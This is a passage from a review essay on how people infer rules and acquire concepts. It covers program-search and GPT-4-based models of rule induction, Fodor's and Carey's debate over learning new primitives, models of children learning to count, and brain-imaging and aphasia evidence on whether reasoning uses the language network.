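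1. Memorise the example as it stands: F[1, 3, 9, 7] = [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7].
2. Break it into smaller steps: F of 1 followed by [3, 9, 7] is 1, 1 followed by F[3, 9, 7], and F of 3 followed by [9, 7] is 3, 3 followed by F[9, 7], and so on.
3. Line up the steps and replace whatever differs with variables: F of x followed by y is x, x followed by F(y).

The second and third moves use the structure of the examples, so the model does not have to hit on "x, x" by chance. It still searches by a random walk, but the walk is over sequences of transformations, where a small change can alter the resulting program completely. The prior takes both into account:

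P(hypothesis) ∝ √(P(transformations) × P(resulting program))

The harder function shows why the second factor matters. The model can find it by memorising the examples and lining them up, which takes even fewer steps than finding doubling. But the resulting program is long and improbable, so the model, like people, needs more examples before accepting it.

With 500,000 search steps per trial, MPL and Fleet, an ordinary random search over programs, both matched people's performance. With 5,000 steps, MPL still learned at 84 per cent or more of its earlier rate, while Fleet's rate fell sharply. Rule and colleagues judged whether a person could plausibly take 5,000 steps by looking at how long people took to answer, typically about 15 seconds and sometimes 30. If a mental step takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, a person could take 3,000 to 6,000 steps in 30 seconds, but if a step takes half a second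 or more, they could take at most 60. With 50 or even 20 steps, MPL did worse but remained within the range of human performance.

MPL's speed depends on having the right transformations, and Rule and colleagues chose both the transformations and the functions. They say that most of the 100 functions emphasise kinds of reasoning that MPL can use. But MPL never gave a correct answer on 12 of the 100, all of which require repeating an operation along the list. For 11 of those 12, it lacked a suitable transformation. People found some of the 12 fairly easy, such as adding up or reversing a list, and their accuracy on these was well above 50 per cent. People must therefore have more transformations than MPL, or some other source of good guesses.

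### Guesses from a language model

A large language model is one such source. Piriyakulkij and colleagues use GPT-4 to revise a small pool of hypotheses as the examples arrive. Each hypothesis pairs an English description with a Python program. After every example, the model takes three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads all the examples so far and the whole current pool, and proposes a few new or revised hypotheses.
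2. The computer weights each hypothesis by its prior, which comes from the English, and its likelihood, which comes from the Python.
3. The model draws the next pool at random according to these weights, so that probable hypotheses may appear several times and improbable ones tend to disappear.

In the number game, the prior is proportional to e^(−number of words). "Multiples of three" has three words and "numbers from 21 to 39" has five, so the shorter description starts out about seven times as probable (e² ≈ 7.4). This prior is much simpler than the one Ellis tuned with 384 weights, though Piriyakulkij and colleagues do fit the assumed rate of wrong labels to people's answers. They also use a different prior for list functions, where doubling a description's length only halves its probability. The modellers therefore choose how strongly the prior favours short descriptions rather than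 deriving it from the theory.

On the 250 list functions, the new model predicted which functions people would find hard while making only five proposals after each example. Its predictions were far better than those of the model by Rule and colleagues, which made 500,000. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of functions, because Rule and colleagues had tested their model only on the first 100, and the other 150 came from a language with many more primitives than their model had. On how accuracy changed from trial to trial, the new model came closest to people for 70 of 100 functions. The older model and a version of the new one that considers all the examples at once were each closest for about half of the other 30.

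The small pool also implements Goodman and colleagues' suggestion that people are sensitive to the order of examples because they keep only a few hypotheses. An experiment by Thaker and colleagues on the number game tests this. Some participants saw 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39, in that order. They tended to infer "numbers around 30" and keep that idea, even though every number after the 31 was a multiple of three. Others saw the same numbers with the 31 moved to second from last, and they tended to infer "multiples of three" and disregard the 31.

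The language-and-code model reproduces both results. After 30 and 31, "multiples of three" is a poor hypothesis, so it is likely to drop out of the pool and can return only if GPT-4 proposes it again. Participants who had to memorise three other numbers at the same time held on to their early ideas more strongly, although the extra task made almost no difference when the 31 came early. Shrinking the model's pool from 70 hypotheses to 20 imitates the effect of the extra task.

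A small pool might also explain some of what Zhao and colleagues found. A learner who remembers "stripes × old length" could revise it to "stripes × old length − spots" without having stored the fragment as a new primitive. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing whether people reuse the fragment in an unrelated problem, where revising the old hypothesis would not help.

### Choosing one's own examples

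Experimenters usually make the search easier by supplying examples that point to the rule. In *The troubled mind*, a conference talk, Schulz (2018) points out that laboratory examples come from the target rule, whereas someone trying to think of a new idea doesn't know the target and can't count on such examples. Rule and colleagues went further than most, generating a million sets of examples for each function and choosing the best by a score designed for that function. Choosing examples this carefully helps a model that extracts rules from their structure, and it also helps people.

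In the game Zendo, players lose part of this help because they create their own examples. They build arrangements of coloured shapes and learn whether each one follows a hidden rule. In the human data that Piriyakulkij and colleagues used, each participant built seven arrangements and then judged eight new ones.

To play the game, their model has GPT-4 suggest arrangements and builds the one with the highest expected information gain, which is the one expected to change the probabilities of its hypotheses the most. Suppose four rules are equally probable. An arrangement that fits two of them eliminates two rules whatever the answer, a gain of one bit. An arrangement that fits only one has an expected gain of 0.81 bits, because the likely answer, "no", eliminates only one rule. An arrangement that fits all four has an expected gain of zero.

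The model predicted people's judgements better than a Bayesian learner designed for this experiment. Like people, it was more accurate on arrangements that broke the rule than on those that followed it, a pattern that GPT-4 alone did not show. But this asymmetry may come partly from the model's assumptions. In its likelihood, an arrangement that fits the rule gets a "yes" only about 70 per cent of the time, while one that breaks the rule gets a "no" about 90 per cent of the time. If the model's own judgements use the same rates, it will make more mistakes on arrangements that follow the rule, even when it has found the right rule.

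Giving the model more computation made its answers more like people's up to a point, then less like them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues conclude that people consider only a limited number of hypotheses. The result fits that conclusion, but any model that becomes more accurate than people will eventually match them less well, whatever limits people's performance. Researchers can also adjust the size of the search to improve the fit. The evidence would be stronger if a size chosen for one task also predicted people's answers in another.

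### Search hidden in training

One could object that the comparison of five proposals with 500,000 leaves out GPT-4's training. The network processed an enormous amount of human text before it received its first list function, and much of the search for useful rules may have happened then, or in the minds of the people who wrote the text. On this view, the model has moved the search to an earlier stage without reducing it.

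Piriyakulkij and colleagues largely accept this. They treat GPT-4 as a stand-in for whatever associative process suggests ideas to people, and leave open how people become competent adults without as much data as GPT-4 had. They also say their model cannot learn anything the pretrained network does not already understand. Ellis similarly admits that *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* does not explain how the source of good guesses works or how a learner acquires it.

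Their main defence is that training is not enough. GPT-4 alone neither solved the list functions nor matched people's answers, and did both only when its guesses were tested and revised. Newer models may solve the functions without this step. But other networks in the study by Rule and colleagues also show that training does not guarantee good guesses. They trained one, RobustFill, for three days on about 1.6 million random programs, and it still fell well short of people. Codex, a language model trained on billions of lines of code, learned about as many functions as a person at the 25th percentile. Because the functions were online, they also tested Codex on newly generated examples. It did about equally well, so it had probably not memorised the old ones, though it could still have met similar rules in training.

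How much the objection matters depends on what the model is supposed to explain. An adult participant also brings years of experience with numbers and lists, so a model of what that adult does in 15 seconds may reasonably start with a trained source of guesses. We also cannot conclude that a mixture of English and code is a hundred thousand times more efficient to search than a purely symbolic language, because the symbolic learner started without any such training.

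DreamCoder shows that a learner can get some of this training without human text, by practising on problems it invents. In Ellis's comparison on the number game, it practised on 100,000 invented concepts and then considered 10,000 hypotheses for each problem, yet it fitted people's answers less well than the English-based model did with 100. This kind of practice narrows the search, but not yet to a number of guesses that a person could plausibly make. Text written by people may help more because it records which rules people already find worth stating. Researchers could measure how much text contributes by training networks on different amounts of it, including amounts close to what a child hears, and counting how many proposals each network needs.

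## Whether learning can add concepts the learner could not already express

A better search finds rules faster, but only rules that the learner's language can express. The logical learner with 28 primitives could never have learned "shapes with the majority colour", however many examples it saw. If people are like that learner, their starting primitives limit what they can ever think. Fodor accepted this and concluded that even concepts such as "carburetor" are innate.

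### Fodor's puzzle

The argument starts from the same premise as Fodor's case for an inner language, that concept learning is hypothesis testing. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, presents it in a form due to the philosopher Georges Rey:

1. All learning consists of confirming hypotheses.
2. A learner can form hypotheses about a new concept only by combining concepts it already has, using logical operations.
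3. Most concepts that a single simple word expresses, such as "dog", are not combinations of other concepts.
4. To learn such a concept, a learner would have to confirm a hypothesis that already contains it. Nobody can therefore learn it.

A learner without quantifiers cannot state the rule "tallest", which means "taller than every other". More examples can make one of the learner's hypotheses more probable than another, but they cannot supply "every". On this argument, learning never adds expressive power, so the primitives must be innate. If most words also have no definition, the list of primitives is enormous. Carey puts the number of simple words in the Oxford English Dictionary at over 500,000, and calls the conclusion "Mad Dog Nativism".

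In 1975 Fodor still accepted that people can learn complex concepts by combining simple ones, but in *LOT 2* (2008) he denied this too. He argued that to learn "green or triangular" by testing hypotheses, a learner has to consider whether the members of some category are the things that are green or triangular. Anyone who can consider this already has the concept, so the learner gains only a belief about that category, or about what a word means. Fodor did not claim that infants think about carburetors, and he accepted that experience can cause a concept to appear, but he denied that this process is learning.

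Most of the experiments on rule induction are compatible with this view. A participant who works out that "wudsy" means "circle or blue" may have learned only what a word applies to. The logical models also start with a fixed set of primitives.

### Building a concept and having it

One reply is that being able to build a concept is different from having it. A learner must represent a hypothesis while testing it, but need not have represented it earlier. The concept can therefore be new in the way that a sentence made of old words can be new. For example, before a random walk over formulas first assembles "circle and blue", the learner has the parts and a way to join them, but no representation of the combination. Afterwards it can store the combination, use it to classify objects and build on it.

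On this reply, learning adds no expressive power, but that conclusion is fairly harmless. Fodor could object that assembling a formula is not learning, because evidence becomes relevant only when the learner tests the formula. But in the models, evidence also guides the assembly. The random walk tends to revise formulas that already fit fairly well, and the model by Rule and colleagues builds programs from the examples themselves.

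Rey uses a similar distinction to defend Fodor. He says that people "possess" every concept that could ever become available to them, and "manifest" a concept once they can think with it, so learning changes only which concepts they manifest. Carey answers that possession in this sense is empty, since even the strongest opponent of innate ideas agrees that infants have the potential to acquire the concepts they later acquire. The interesting question is what a learner can think with now, and how that changes.

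The distinction does not help with concepts that have no parts. If "dog" is not a combination of other concepts, no search through combinations will produce it.

### New symbols without definitions

Carey denies both that all learning is hypothesis testing and that new concepts must be combinations of old ones. One of her counterexamples is the indigo bunting, a songbird that migrates by the stars. The stars that mark north change over thousands of years, so each bird has to learn them. A nestling registers the point around which the night sky turns and stores the pattern of stars around that point. When experimenters made a planetarium sky turn around a different point, the birds later used that point as north. The bird does not choose between hypotheses or define north in terms of anything else.

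Fodor could say that the bird acquires this representation without learning it. Carey counts the process as learning because the bird's representation changes in response to relevant information. The choice of word matters less than the bird's new ability to represent a direction it could not represent before.

Carey argues that people acquire concepts of kinds in a similar way. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can store a new symbol that means roughly "the same kind of animal as that one". This is not a definition, because the person can revise any belief about kangaroos, including the belief that they are a separate kind. A critic might reply that the new concept is still a combination of "same kind" and "that one", which were already available. But "that one" refers to a kangaroo only because a kangaroo is there, and no combination of the person's earlier symbols could have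 supplied that reference.

In both cases, the learner already has an evolved capacity that can use the new symbol. The bunting has a navigation system that depends on identifying north, and people expect objects to come in kinds. Number is a harder test because, on Carey's account, children have no such system for a concept like "exactly seven".

### From reciting numbers to counting

American middle-class children can usually recite a list of number words shortly after their second birthday, but they take another year and a half or more to learn how counting works. Psychologists identify the stages of this learning by asking a child to hand over a certain number of objects.

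| Stage | What the child can do |
|---|---|
| One-knower | Gives one object for "one", and more than one for any other number word |
| Two-knower, seven to nine months later | Gives one or two correctly, and a handful for "three" and above |
| Three-knower, and sometimes four-knower | Gives up to three or four correctly |
| Full counter, at about three and a half | Gives the right number for any word in the memorised list |

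The last step is surprising because children, after learning three or four number words one at a time, work out the rest of the list all at once instead of learning "five" and then "six".

Carey finds three earlier systems with some numerical content. One keeps a separate mental symbol for each object, but infants can track only about three objects with it. Another estimates the size of a collection but cannot distinguish 10 from 11. The third is the grammar of words such as "a" and "some". Some languages have grammatical forms for exactly two or three things, but none has one for exactly seven.

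Carey (2004) proposed bootstrapping to explain how children get beyond these systems. The child first memorises "one, two, three, four" as a list of placeholders with no more meaning than "a, b, c, d", and learns to point at objects while reciting it. Separately, the child links "one", "two" and "three" to stored mental models of small collections, and checks whether a word applies by pairing the items in the model with the objects in view. At some point the child notices that counting three objects ends on the word it already uses for three objects. It then draws an analogy between moving one word along the list and adding one object to a collection, and extends this to the later words.

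### A model of the jump

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, turned this story into a Bayesian model. The learner looks for a rule that takes a set of objects and gives a number word. It has 15 primitives:

| Family | Primitives |
|---|---|
| Tests of small sets | Has exactly one member; exactly two; exactly three |
| Operations on sets | Pick one member; remove one set from another; union; intersection |
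| Logic | And; or; not; if … then … otherwise |
| The memorised list | Next word; previous word; same word |
| Recursion | Apply the whole rule again, to another set |

A two-knower's rule is "if the set has one member, 'one'; if it has two, 'two'; otherwise undefined". The full counter's rule uses recursion, which means that it refers to itself:

count(S) = "one" if S has exactly one member; otherwise the word after count(S with one member removed)

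For three ducks, the rule removes one duck at a time until a single duck is left, which gives "one". It then moves one word along the list for each duck it removed, to "two" and then "three". The same rule works for a set of any size, as long as the list has enough words.

The prior is the one from Rational Rules, with an extra penalty for recursion. In the main simulation, this penalty makes a recursive rule about 72 billion times (e²⁵) less probable before the learner sees any data. The likelihood assumes that speakers use the right word 75 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of the ten words at random. The right word therefore has a probability of 0.775, and each wrong word has a probability of 0.025. If a rule leaves a set undefined, every word has a probability of 0.1. A rule therefore does better to leave a set undefined than to give the wrong word, which is why the learner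 does not call every large set "three".

When a three-knower hears "five" for a set of five, the recursive rule makes that word 7.75 times as probable as the three-knower's rule does (0.775 / 0.1). If the two rules were otherwise equally probable, 13 such examples would outweigh the penalty (7.75¹³ ≈ 360 billion). Words above "three" are rare in speech to children, so these examples accumulate slowly. Once they have nearly cancelled the penalty, a few more make the recursive rule much more probable, which explains the sudden jump. After 200 examples of all kinds, the best recursive rule is about 59,000 times as probable as the best three-knower rule.

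The model goes through the stages in the right order and does not adopt the many odd rules it could express, such as one that defines "two" but not "one". The timing is less impressive, because the size of the penalty is adjustable. A wide range of penalties, from about e²⁰ to e⁶⁵, produces roughly the right stages, but without any extra penalty the learner makes the jump soon after learning "one".

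### What comes after nine

The best-known objection to bootstrapping predates this model. In *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) imagine twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" refer to. Both infer that the next word on the list stands for one more object. Fran then learns ordinary English counting. Jan learns a list that goes from "nine" to "none" and then starts again, so she says "none" for ten cookies and "one" for eleven. Jan's system fits the inference as well as Fran's but has only ten numbers, so the inference cannot be what gives children the natural numbers.

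The model's results address part of this objection. The model can express circular systems, and it learns one that restarts after "five" if the examples follow that pattern. With ordinary examples it does not learn such systems, because their rules are longer and predict the wrong words for larger sets. It therefore does not need an innate rule against them.

Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, answer instead that Jan's word "two" never meant exactly two, because it also applies to twelve and twenty-two. If children start with definite concepts of one, two and three, they have ruled out Jan's system before they make the inference. This answer works, but only by assuming that children start with more. Margolis and Laurence suggest a number module with a modest amount of innate content.

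Neither answer fully deals with what Rips and colleagues see as the root of the problem. Once children reach the end of the list they have memorised, "the next word" is undefined, and nothing they have learned implies that the list continues for ever. Piantadosi and colleagues' model explains how a child learns the meanings of a finite list of words. They acknowledge that they do not model the step from there to an endless list, and suggest that children infer it from the many cases in which the next word was new. Some children get it wrong for a while. One told an experimenter that the numbers stop at "million and ninety-nine" and then go back to zero. Carey also treats the idea that there is no highest number as a later achievement.

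### Whether counting adds expressive power

Carey and the modellers disagree about what the jump means for Fodor. Piantadosi and colleagues hold that new ideas come from new combinations. Their learner could express the recursive rule from the start, so they accept Fodor's view of expressive power and show how much a learner can do within its limits. Carey objects that real bootstrapping is different. In the model, knowing "one" and "two" does not help the learner find the recursive rule, which it could in principle find first. The modellers also gave the learner 15 suitable primitives, whereas a child knows many other things and must ignore most of them.

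According to the model, more counting practice with "one", "two" and "three" should not help a three-knower, who already understands those words. If the jump depends on an analogy between the count list and small collections, such practice should help. In *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, Das, Cheyette and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which it did. That result counts against the model's account of what triggers the jump, but not against the idea that children end up with a recursive rule.

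Das and colleagues also object that the 2012 model builds in the primitives Fodor asks about. In their own model, the learner invents a new type of mental object, a number defined by its place in the list, after noticing the analogy. But this learner chooses from 75 candidate systems that the researchers wrote in advance, including full counting, and it has a general ability to define recursive types. Their model may better describe how children find the idea, but Fodor could raise the same objection to it.

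Carey cites Alex, an African grey parrot whom Irene Pepperberg had trained for over 30 years, as evidence that learners can go beyond their data. Alex could label sets of one to six objects. Pepperberg taught him names for the numerals 7 and 8, and then that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. When she first showed him seven objects and asked how many there were, he answered with his word for "seven". He later picked out the set of seven or eight blocks from among other sets on 11 of 12 trials. Nobody had ever paired those words with sets of objects, so Alex could not have learned them as the 2012 model does. But the experiment does not establish that he was previously unable to represent seven, because, as Carey notes, nobody knows how precise his sense of approximate number was.

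Whether learning to count adds expressive power depends on what logic children start with. Gottlob Frege derived arithmetic from quantifiers and the principle that two collections are equal in number if their members can be paired one to one. If infants had both in a usable form, they could in principle define "seven" before learning to count. Carey says she would then withdraw the claim that bootstrapping increases expressive power, but not her account of how children actually learn. She doubts that infants have these resources, but acknowledges that researchers know very little about infants' logic.

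### Building everything from two operations

Another reply accepts that learners have all their expressive power from the start, but denies that this requires many innate concepts. Piantadosi developed it most fully in *The Computational Origin of Representation* (2021). The starting point is a mathematical result about two operations called S and K, which are enough to express any computation. They work by rearranging whatever follows them:

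- K x y becomes x
- S x y z becomes x z (y z)

Neither operation represents anything by itself, but combinations of them can behave like logical concepts. Let "true" be whatever picks the first of two items, and "false" whatever picks the second. Then K is "true", and SK is "false", because S K x y becomes K y (x y), which becomes y. "A or B" is A K B. If A is true, it picks the first item, K, which is "true". If A is false, it picks B, so the result is the value of B. "Or" can be written using only the two operations as S (S K K) (K K). A learner could therefore acquire "or" by finding a combination that behaves in the right way, and could acquire numbers and family trees similarly.

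*Learning and the language of thought* (Piantadosi, 2011) had already described the general position as nativism about the "scaffolding" and empiricism about complex concepts. It also challenges the premise that most words express concepts without parts. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that "bureaucrat" could be a program even if nobody can define it. A program can be far longer than a dictionary entry, so the failure to find short definitions does not show that the concept has no parts.

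This makes Fodor's conclusion much less surprising, but leaves two difficulties. The first is that an expression's form doesn't settle its meaning. In the usual encoding of numbers with such operations, zero and "false" are the same expression, and only the learner's use of it can make it mean one rather than the other. Piantadosi accepts this and argues that a symbol gets its meaning from its role. That is plausible for "or" and "zero", but no arrangement of S and K will pick out blue things unless something connects it to the eyes. The innate stock must therefore include at least the senses.

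The second difficulty is how much searching the learner must do. "Or" takes six symbols in this language, and most useful concepts would take far more. The poor performance of the NAND language suggests that adults do not rank rules by their length in so small a vocabulary. A learner could avoid long searches by storing useful combinations as new primitives, as DreamCoder does.

### Symbols that start without a meaning

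All these learners have symbols whose meanings either a researcher or evolution supplied, or that they define using such symbols. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, built a neural network called NEO that begins with a set of symbols that mean nothing. Its training data are pairs of observations, before and after some change, with no descriptions or labels. To explain a pair, NEO takes four steps:

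1. One network turns the first observation into a list of numbers, the current state.
2. Another compares this state with the target and picks a symbol.
3. A third network, shared by all the symbols, changes the state according to the chosen symbol.
4. NEO repeats the choice and the change until the state matches the target closely enough.

The sequence of symbols is a small program. Training adjusts the networks so that the programs reproduce the observations, and each symbol comes to mean the change it produces. For instance, a symbol that ends up turning a shape means "rotate".

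NEO could cheat by giving each complicated change its own symbol, or by breaking simple changes into needless steps. Baek and colleagues discourage needless steps by choosing the program length k with the lowest value of

λᵏ × error

where λ is a number greater than 1. If λ is 1.1, an extra step is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than about 9 per cent. To test whether a program captures a general rule, they infer it from one pair and apply it to a different starting observation. They report that NEO can explain new combinations of familiar changes, including programs longer than any in training.

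This is the clearest challenge to the premise that learners can only combine the concepts they already have. Before training, no symbol in NEO means "rotate". Small adjustments to the connection strengths gradually give a symbol that meaning, without NEO defining "rotate" or testing a hypothesis about what the symbol means. Fodor could reply that the network's design already limits which meanings are possible. That is true, but it means the network has the concept only in Rey's empty sense, since a setting it might later reach does not yet represent anything.

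NEO still starts with a good deal of structure. Its designers choose the maximum number of symbols, pretrain the networks that read and produce observations, and require every explanation to be a sequence of steps. Each symbol stands for a change to a scene, and a program applies these changes in order. NEO has no "or" and no way to refer to every object, so it does not show how a learner without quantifiers could come to think "tallest".

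## Whether people use their language system to infer rules

Human children do come to think "tallest", and they also learn the word. Adults who work out that "wudsy" means the tallest may use the word itself, in an unspoken English sentence. Comparing models of rule learning cannot settle this, because models with English hypotheses and models with logical ones fit people's answers almost equally well. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) therefore scanned healthy adults to see whether the areas that process language are active while people infer rules. They also tested whether two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, could still infer rules.

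### Locating the language network in each person

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The areas that process language are mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, close to areas that do other work, and their exact position varies from person to person. If researchers simply averaged many brains, they could easily confuse neighbouring areas. Kean and colleagues therefore located the language network separately in each participant. An earlier version of the paper, by Kean, Fung and colleagues, in *The Language of Thought is not Language*, describes the procedure:

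1. The participant lies in the scanner and reads sentences and lists of pronounceable nonsense words.
2. The researchers mark five broad regions where language areas usually lie, based on scans of 220 people.
3. Within each region, they select the tenth of the participant's voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that respond most to sentences compared with nonsense words.
4. They choose the voxels with one half of the reading data and measure the response to sentences with the other half. Otherwise, voxels that happened to be active by chance would inflate the result.

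Sentences have grammar and meaningful words, while the nonsense lists have neither, so the selected areas should include those that handle both.

The 29 participants were native English speakers with a mean age of 27. Seventeen of them worked on number lists adapted from Rule and colleagues' task. For example, they saw [5, 7] become [7, 5, 7] and had to predict what would happen to [8, 6, 3]. After eight problems with the same rule, they saw a diagram of the rule and applied it to two more lists. Each participant did this for 40 rules. Both phases involve steps such as reading digits and entering an answer, so comparing them isolates the work of finding the rule.

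Twenty-three participants judged whether conclusions followed from premises. One premise was "If the block is large, then it is not yellow." In an easy problem, participants also learned that the block was large and judged whether it therefore could not be yellow. In a hard one, they learned that it was yellow and judged whether it therefore could not be large. Half the problems used nonsense words, as in "If the tep is ag". Seventeen participants also looked at sets of four geometric patterns and picked the odd one out. In the easy version, they could see the answer at a glance.

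The table shows how the language network responded. The numbers are percentage changes in the fMRI signal.

| Task | Response in the control condition | Additional response in the main condition | P-value of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.74 (nonsense words) | 1.55 (sentences) | under 0.0001 |
| Number lists | 0.14 (applying a rule) | 0.26 (inferring a rule) | 0.02 |
| Deduction | 1.94 (easy problems) | −0.04 (hard problems) | 0.71 |
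| Patterns | −0.22 (easy patterns) | 0.15 (hard patterns) | 0.12 |

Inferring a rule increased the network's activity by 0.26, about a sixth as much as reading sentences did. The total response during inference was 0.40, lower than the response to nonsense words. But the increase was statistically significant, so the statement in the paper's abstract that the network "is not engaged" is a little too strong. Some participants may occasionally have named an operation to themselves.

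The language system's response while participants applied a rule was not reliably different from zero, so comparing rule inference with rule application could have hidden little language use common to both. The deduction problems did produce a strong response, because participants had to read them, but making the deduction harder did not increase it.

These results suggest that inner speech plays at most a limited role in this task. Evelina Fedorenko, who supervised the study, adds in Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* (2026) that a fair number of people report having no inner speech, so complex thought cannot depend on it. fMRI could still miss brief moments of language use, and Kean and colleagues suggest looking for them with electrodes inside the brain.

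Inferring a rule mainly engaged the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that become active in many difficult tasks. The researchers located it with a memory task in which participants kept track of four or eight squares in a grid. The network responded more when people inferred rules than when they applied them, and more to hard patterns than to easy ones (P < 0.001 for both). It did not respond more to hard deductions, which activated other frontal and parietal areas.

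Induction and deduction may not be this separate. A 2025 preprint from the same group, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, describes a network of frontal areas that responds during both. That network is distinct from both the multiple demand network and the language network.

### Two people with severe aphasia

A brain scan shows which areas are active during a task, but not which ones a person needs for it. Kean and colleagues therefore studied two men, G.S. and S.A., who had extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. G.S. was 50, had a graduate degree and had worked in cybersecurity before a stroke two and a half years earlier. S.A. was 78, had left school at 15 and had been a police sergeant. An infection had damaged his brain 33 years earlier.

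The earlier version of the paper gives their scores on language tests.

| Test | Number of items | Score expected from guessing | G.S. | S.A. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding who did what in spoken sentences | 80 | 40 | 22 | 30 |
| The same with written sentences | 80 | 40 | 38 | 46 |
| Judging whether spoken sentences are grammatical | 64 | 32 | 36 | 48 |
| The same with written sentences | 64 | 32 | 44 | 29 |
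| Matching spoken words to pictures | 66 | – | 60 | 51 |
| Matching written words to pictures | 66 | – | 63 | 53 |
| Judging whether words are synonyms | 160 | – | 137 | 135 |
| Naming pictures of things with common names | 20 | – | 19 | 1 |

Both men had severe difficulty with grammar. The sentences in the first two tests were reversible, such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", where only grammar shows who splashed whom. With written sentences, G.S. understood 32 of 40 active sentences but only 6 of 40 passive ones, and S.A. understood 34 active and 12 passive. They seem to have assumed that whoever was named first performed the action.

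The two men had little trouble inferring the rules. They read the number lists on paper and wrote their answers. G.S. solved 39 of 40 rules and S.A. solved 19 of 25. Neither differed significantly from forty people of similar age without brain damage, who each attempted ten rules. On a standard test in which one chooses the missing piece of a pattern, G.S. scored 26 out of 30 and S.A. 25, or 1.8 and 2.3 standard deviations above the average for their ages. G.S. also sketched some of the rules he had found, including "reverse the numbers", so he understood at least some of them well enough to convey them.

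A comparison between one person and a group can detect only a large deficit, so S.A. may have lost some ability to infer rules. On the other hand, the comparison group was much younger than he was, with an average age of 55. G.S.'s result is clearer. If people needed English grammar to infer rules like these, he should have failed on most of them, but he missed only one.

The study is stronger evidence against the idea that people infer rules by constructing sentences than against the idea that they use single words. G.S. could still name common objects, and both men understood most single words, so either could have thought "reverse" or "double" without forming a sentence. S.A. could hardly name anything, but he might have used words he couldn't produce. The scans are some evidence against this, because the language network handles word meanings as well as grammar and was barely active while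 healthy adults inferred rules. But the men's vocabulary survived massive damage to that network, so some knowledge of words may lie outside it.

It also does not test Carruthers's claim that language joins thoughts about different subjects, since the list rules are all about numbers and their order. But it is some evidence against his suggestion that people represent exact numbers in a natural language, because a man who could barely understand a passive sentence could still work out rules about exact numbers. The written digits may have helped him, though.

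### What the study does not cover

The study's most important limit is that both men had used English for more than 40 years before their injuries. Even if children need language to acquire a concept such as "every" or "exactly seven", adults could keep the concept after losing the language. Kean and colleagues say that their research does not address how people acquire logical concepts or learn to reason, and they accept that language can help with both. They add that this would not make the concepts linguistic. People learn many concepts by looking at things, but that does not mean they use their visual system to think with those concepts. The study's findings are therefore compatible with Spelke's view that language first allows children to combine their early knowledge.

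Kean and colleagues also accept that words can help adults during a task. Someone might name an intermediate result so they don't have to keep it in mind, much as they might write down a digit or draw a diagram.

Another limit is the range of tasks. The patients could not do the deduction problems, which required reading, and the pattern test requires both induction and deduction, so the evidence that they could still reason deductively is indirect. The list task also differs from learning "wudsy", where the rules compare objects with one another or involve "or". Some of the list rules come close. One keeps a number only if it differs from every earlier number in the list, and its formal statement contains a quantifier. But a person could follow this rule by going through the list and crossing out repeats, without using the concept "every".

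### Aphasia, interference and names

No rebuttal of the study seems to have been published by early December 2026, but Lupyan (2026) had already argued the other side in January, in response to earlier work from Fedorenko's laboratory. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* points out that people with aphasia often do worse on reasoning tests that involve no words. They also have trouble attending to a single feature, such as when noticing that cherries and bricks are similar in colour. This skill is important in rule induction because a learner testing "wudsy means blue" has to ignore shape and size.

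Kean and colleagues reply that strokes that damage the language network often also damage neighbouring areas, which may be the ones that people need for reasoning. This would explain why language and reasoning deficits tend to occur together, and why some people have only one of them. The cases of G.S. and S.A. are harder to explain if, as Lupyan proposes, the loss of language itself impairs reasoning.

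The success of two patients cannot show how most people infer rules. People may normally use language, and these two men may have found another way, since S.A. had 33 years to do so. The scans make this less likely, because healthy adults used their language network very little on the same kind of problem. Kean says in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language* (Dolan, 2026) that either method alone would leave room for other explanations.

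Lupyan's other main evidence comes from interference experiments, in which people do a task while something else keeps their language system busy. Lupyan reports that such interference makes people worse at learning rules and at attending to a single feature. Kean and colleagues set a high standard for experiments of this kind:

- The experiment needs a non-verbal distraction that is as difficult as the verbal one.
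- The verbal distraction has to disrupt the main task reliably more than the non-verbal one does.
- The non-verbal distraction has to disrupt some other task, to show that it is a real distraction.

They know of no experiment that clearly shows that words or grammar play a role in thinking. The study in which repeating speech stopped adults from combining geometry with colour comes fairly close, since a rhythm task at least as demanding had little effect. But those participants were trying to find a corner of a room rather than infer a rule.

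Kean and colleagues also object that many verbal distractions, such as repeating syllables, mainly occupy areas for hearing and articulating speech rather than the language network. This objection is reasonable, but it would also weaken some of the evidence for a language of thought. Defenders of that view cite experiments in which people remember objects' features in the usual way while repeating words, and argue that those people cannot be relying on language. If repeating words leaves most of the language network free, they could still be relying on it.

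The best evidence that language affects rule learning comes from names. According to Lupyan, people learn categories more easily when the categories have names, or parts that are easy to name, even if their experience is otherwise the same. This could mean that people state their hypotheses in words. It could also mean that names draw attention to the right features, or make some hypotheses come to mind sooner, as English does in Ellis's model. Lupyan does not insist on the first explanation, and writes that the effects of language on thought "do not imply that the medium of thinking or perceiving is linguistic". The two sides therefore disagree less about the format of hypotheses than about how much a person could think without ever having learned a language.

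### Infants and baboons

Infants and animals can't think in sentences, so any logical operations they use must have some other format. Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues argued in 2018 that infants can reason by exclusion before they can talk. But two-and-a-half-year-olds failed Mody and Carey's four-cup task, and other researchers have found failures at later ages on more complex tasks. Kean and colleagues suggest that children may need a certain amount of language before they can reason by exclusion, or that they may lack the memory and self-control the tasks require. These explanations are hard to separate because language, memory and self-control all improve at the same age.

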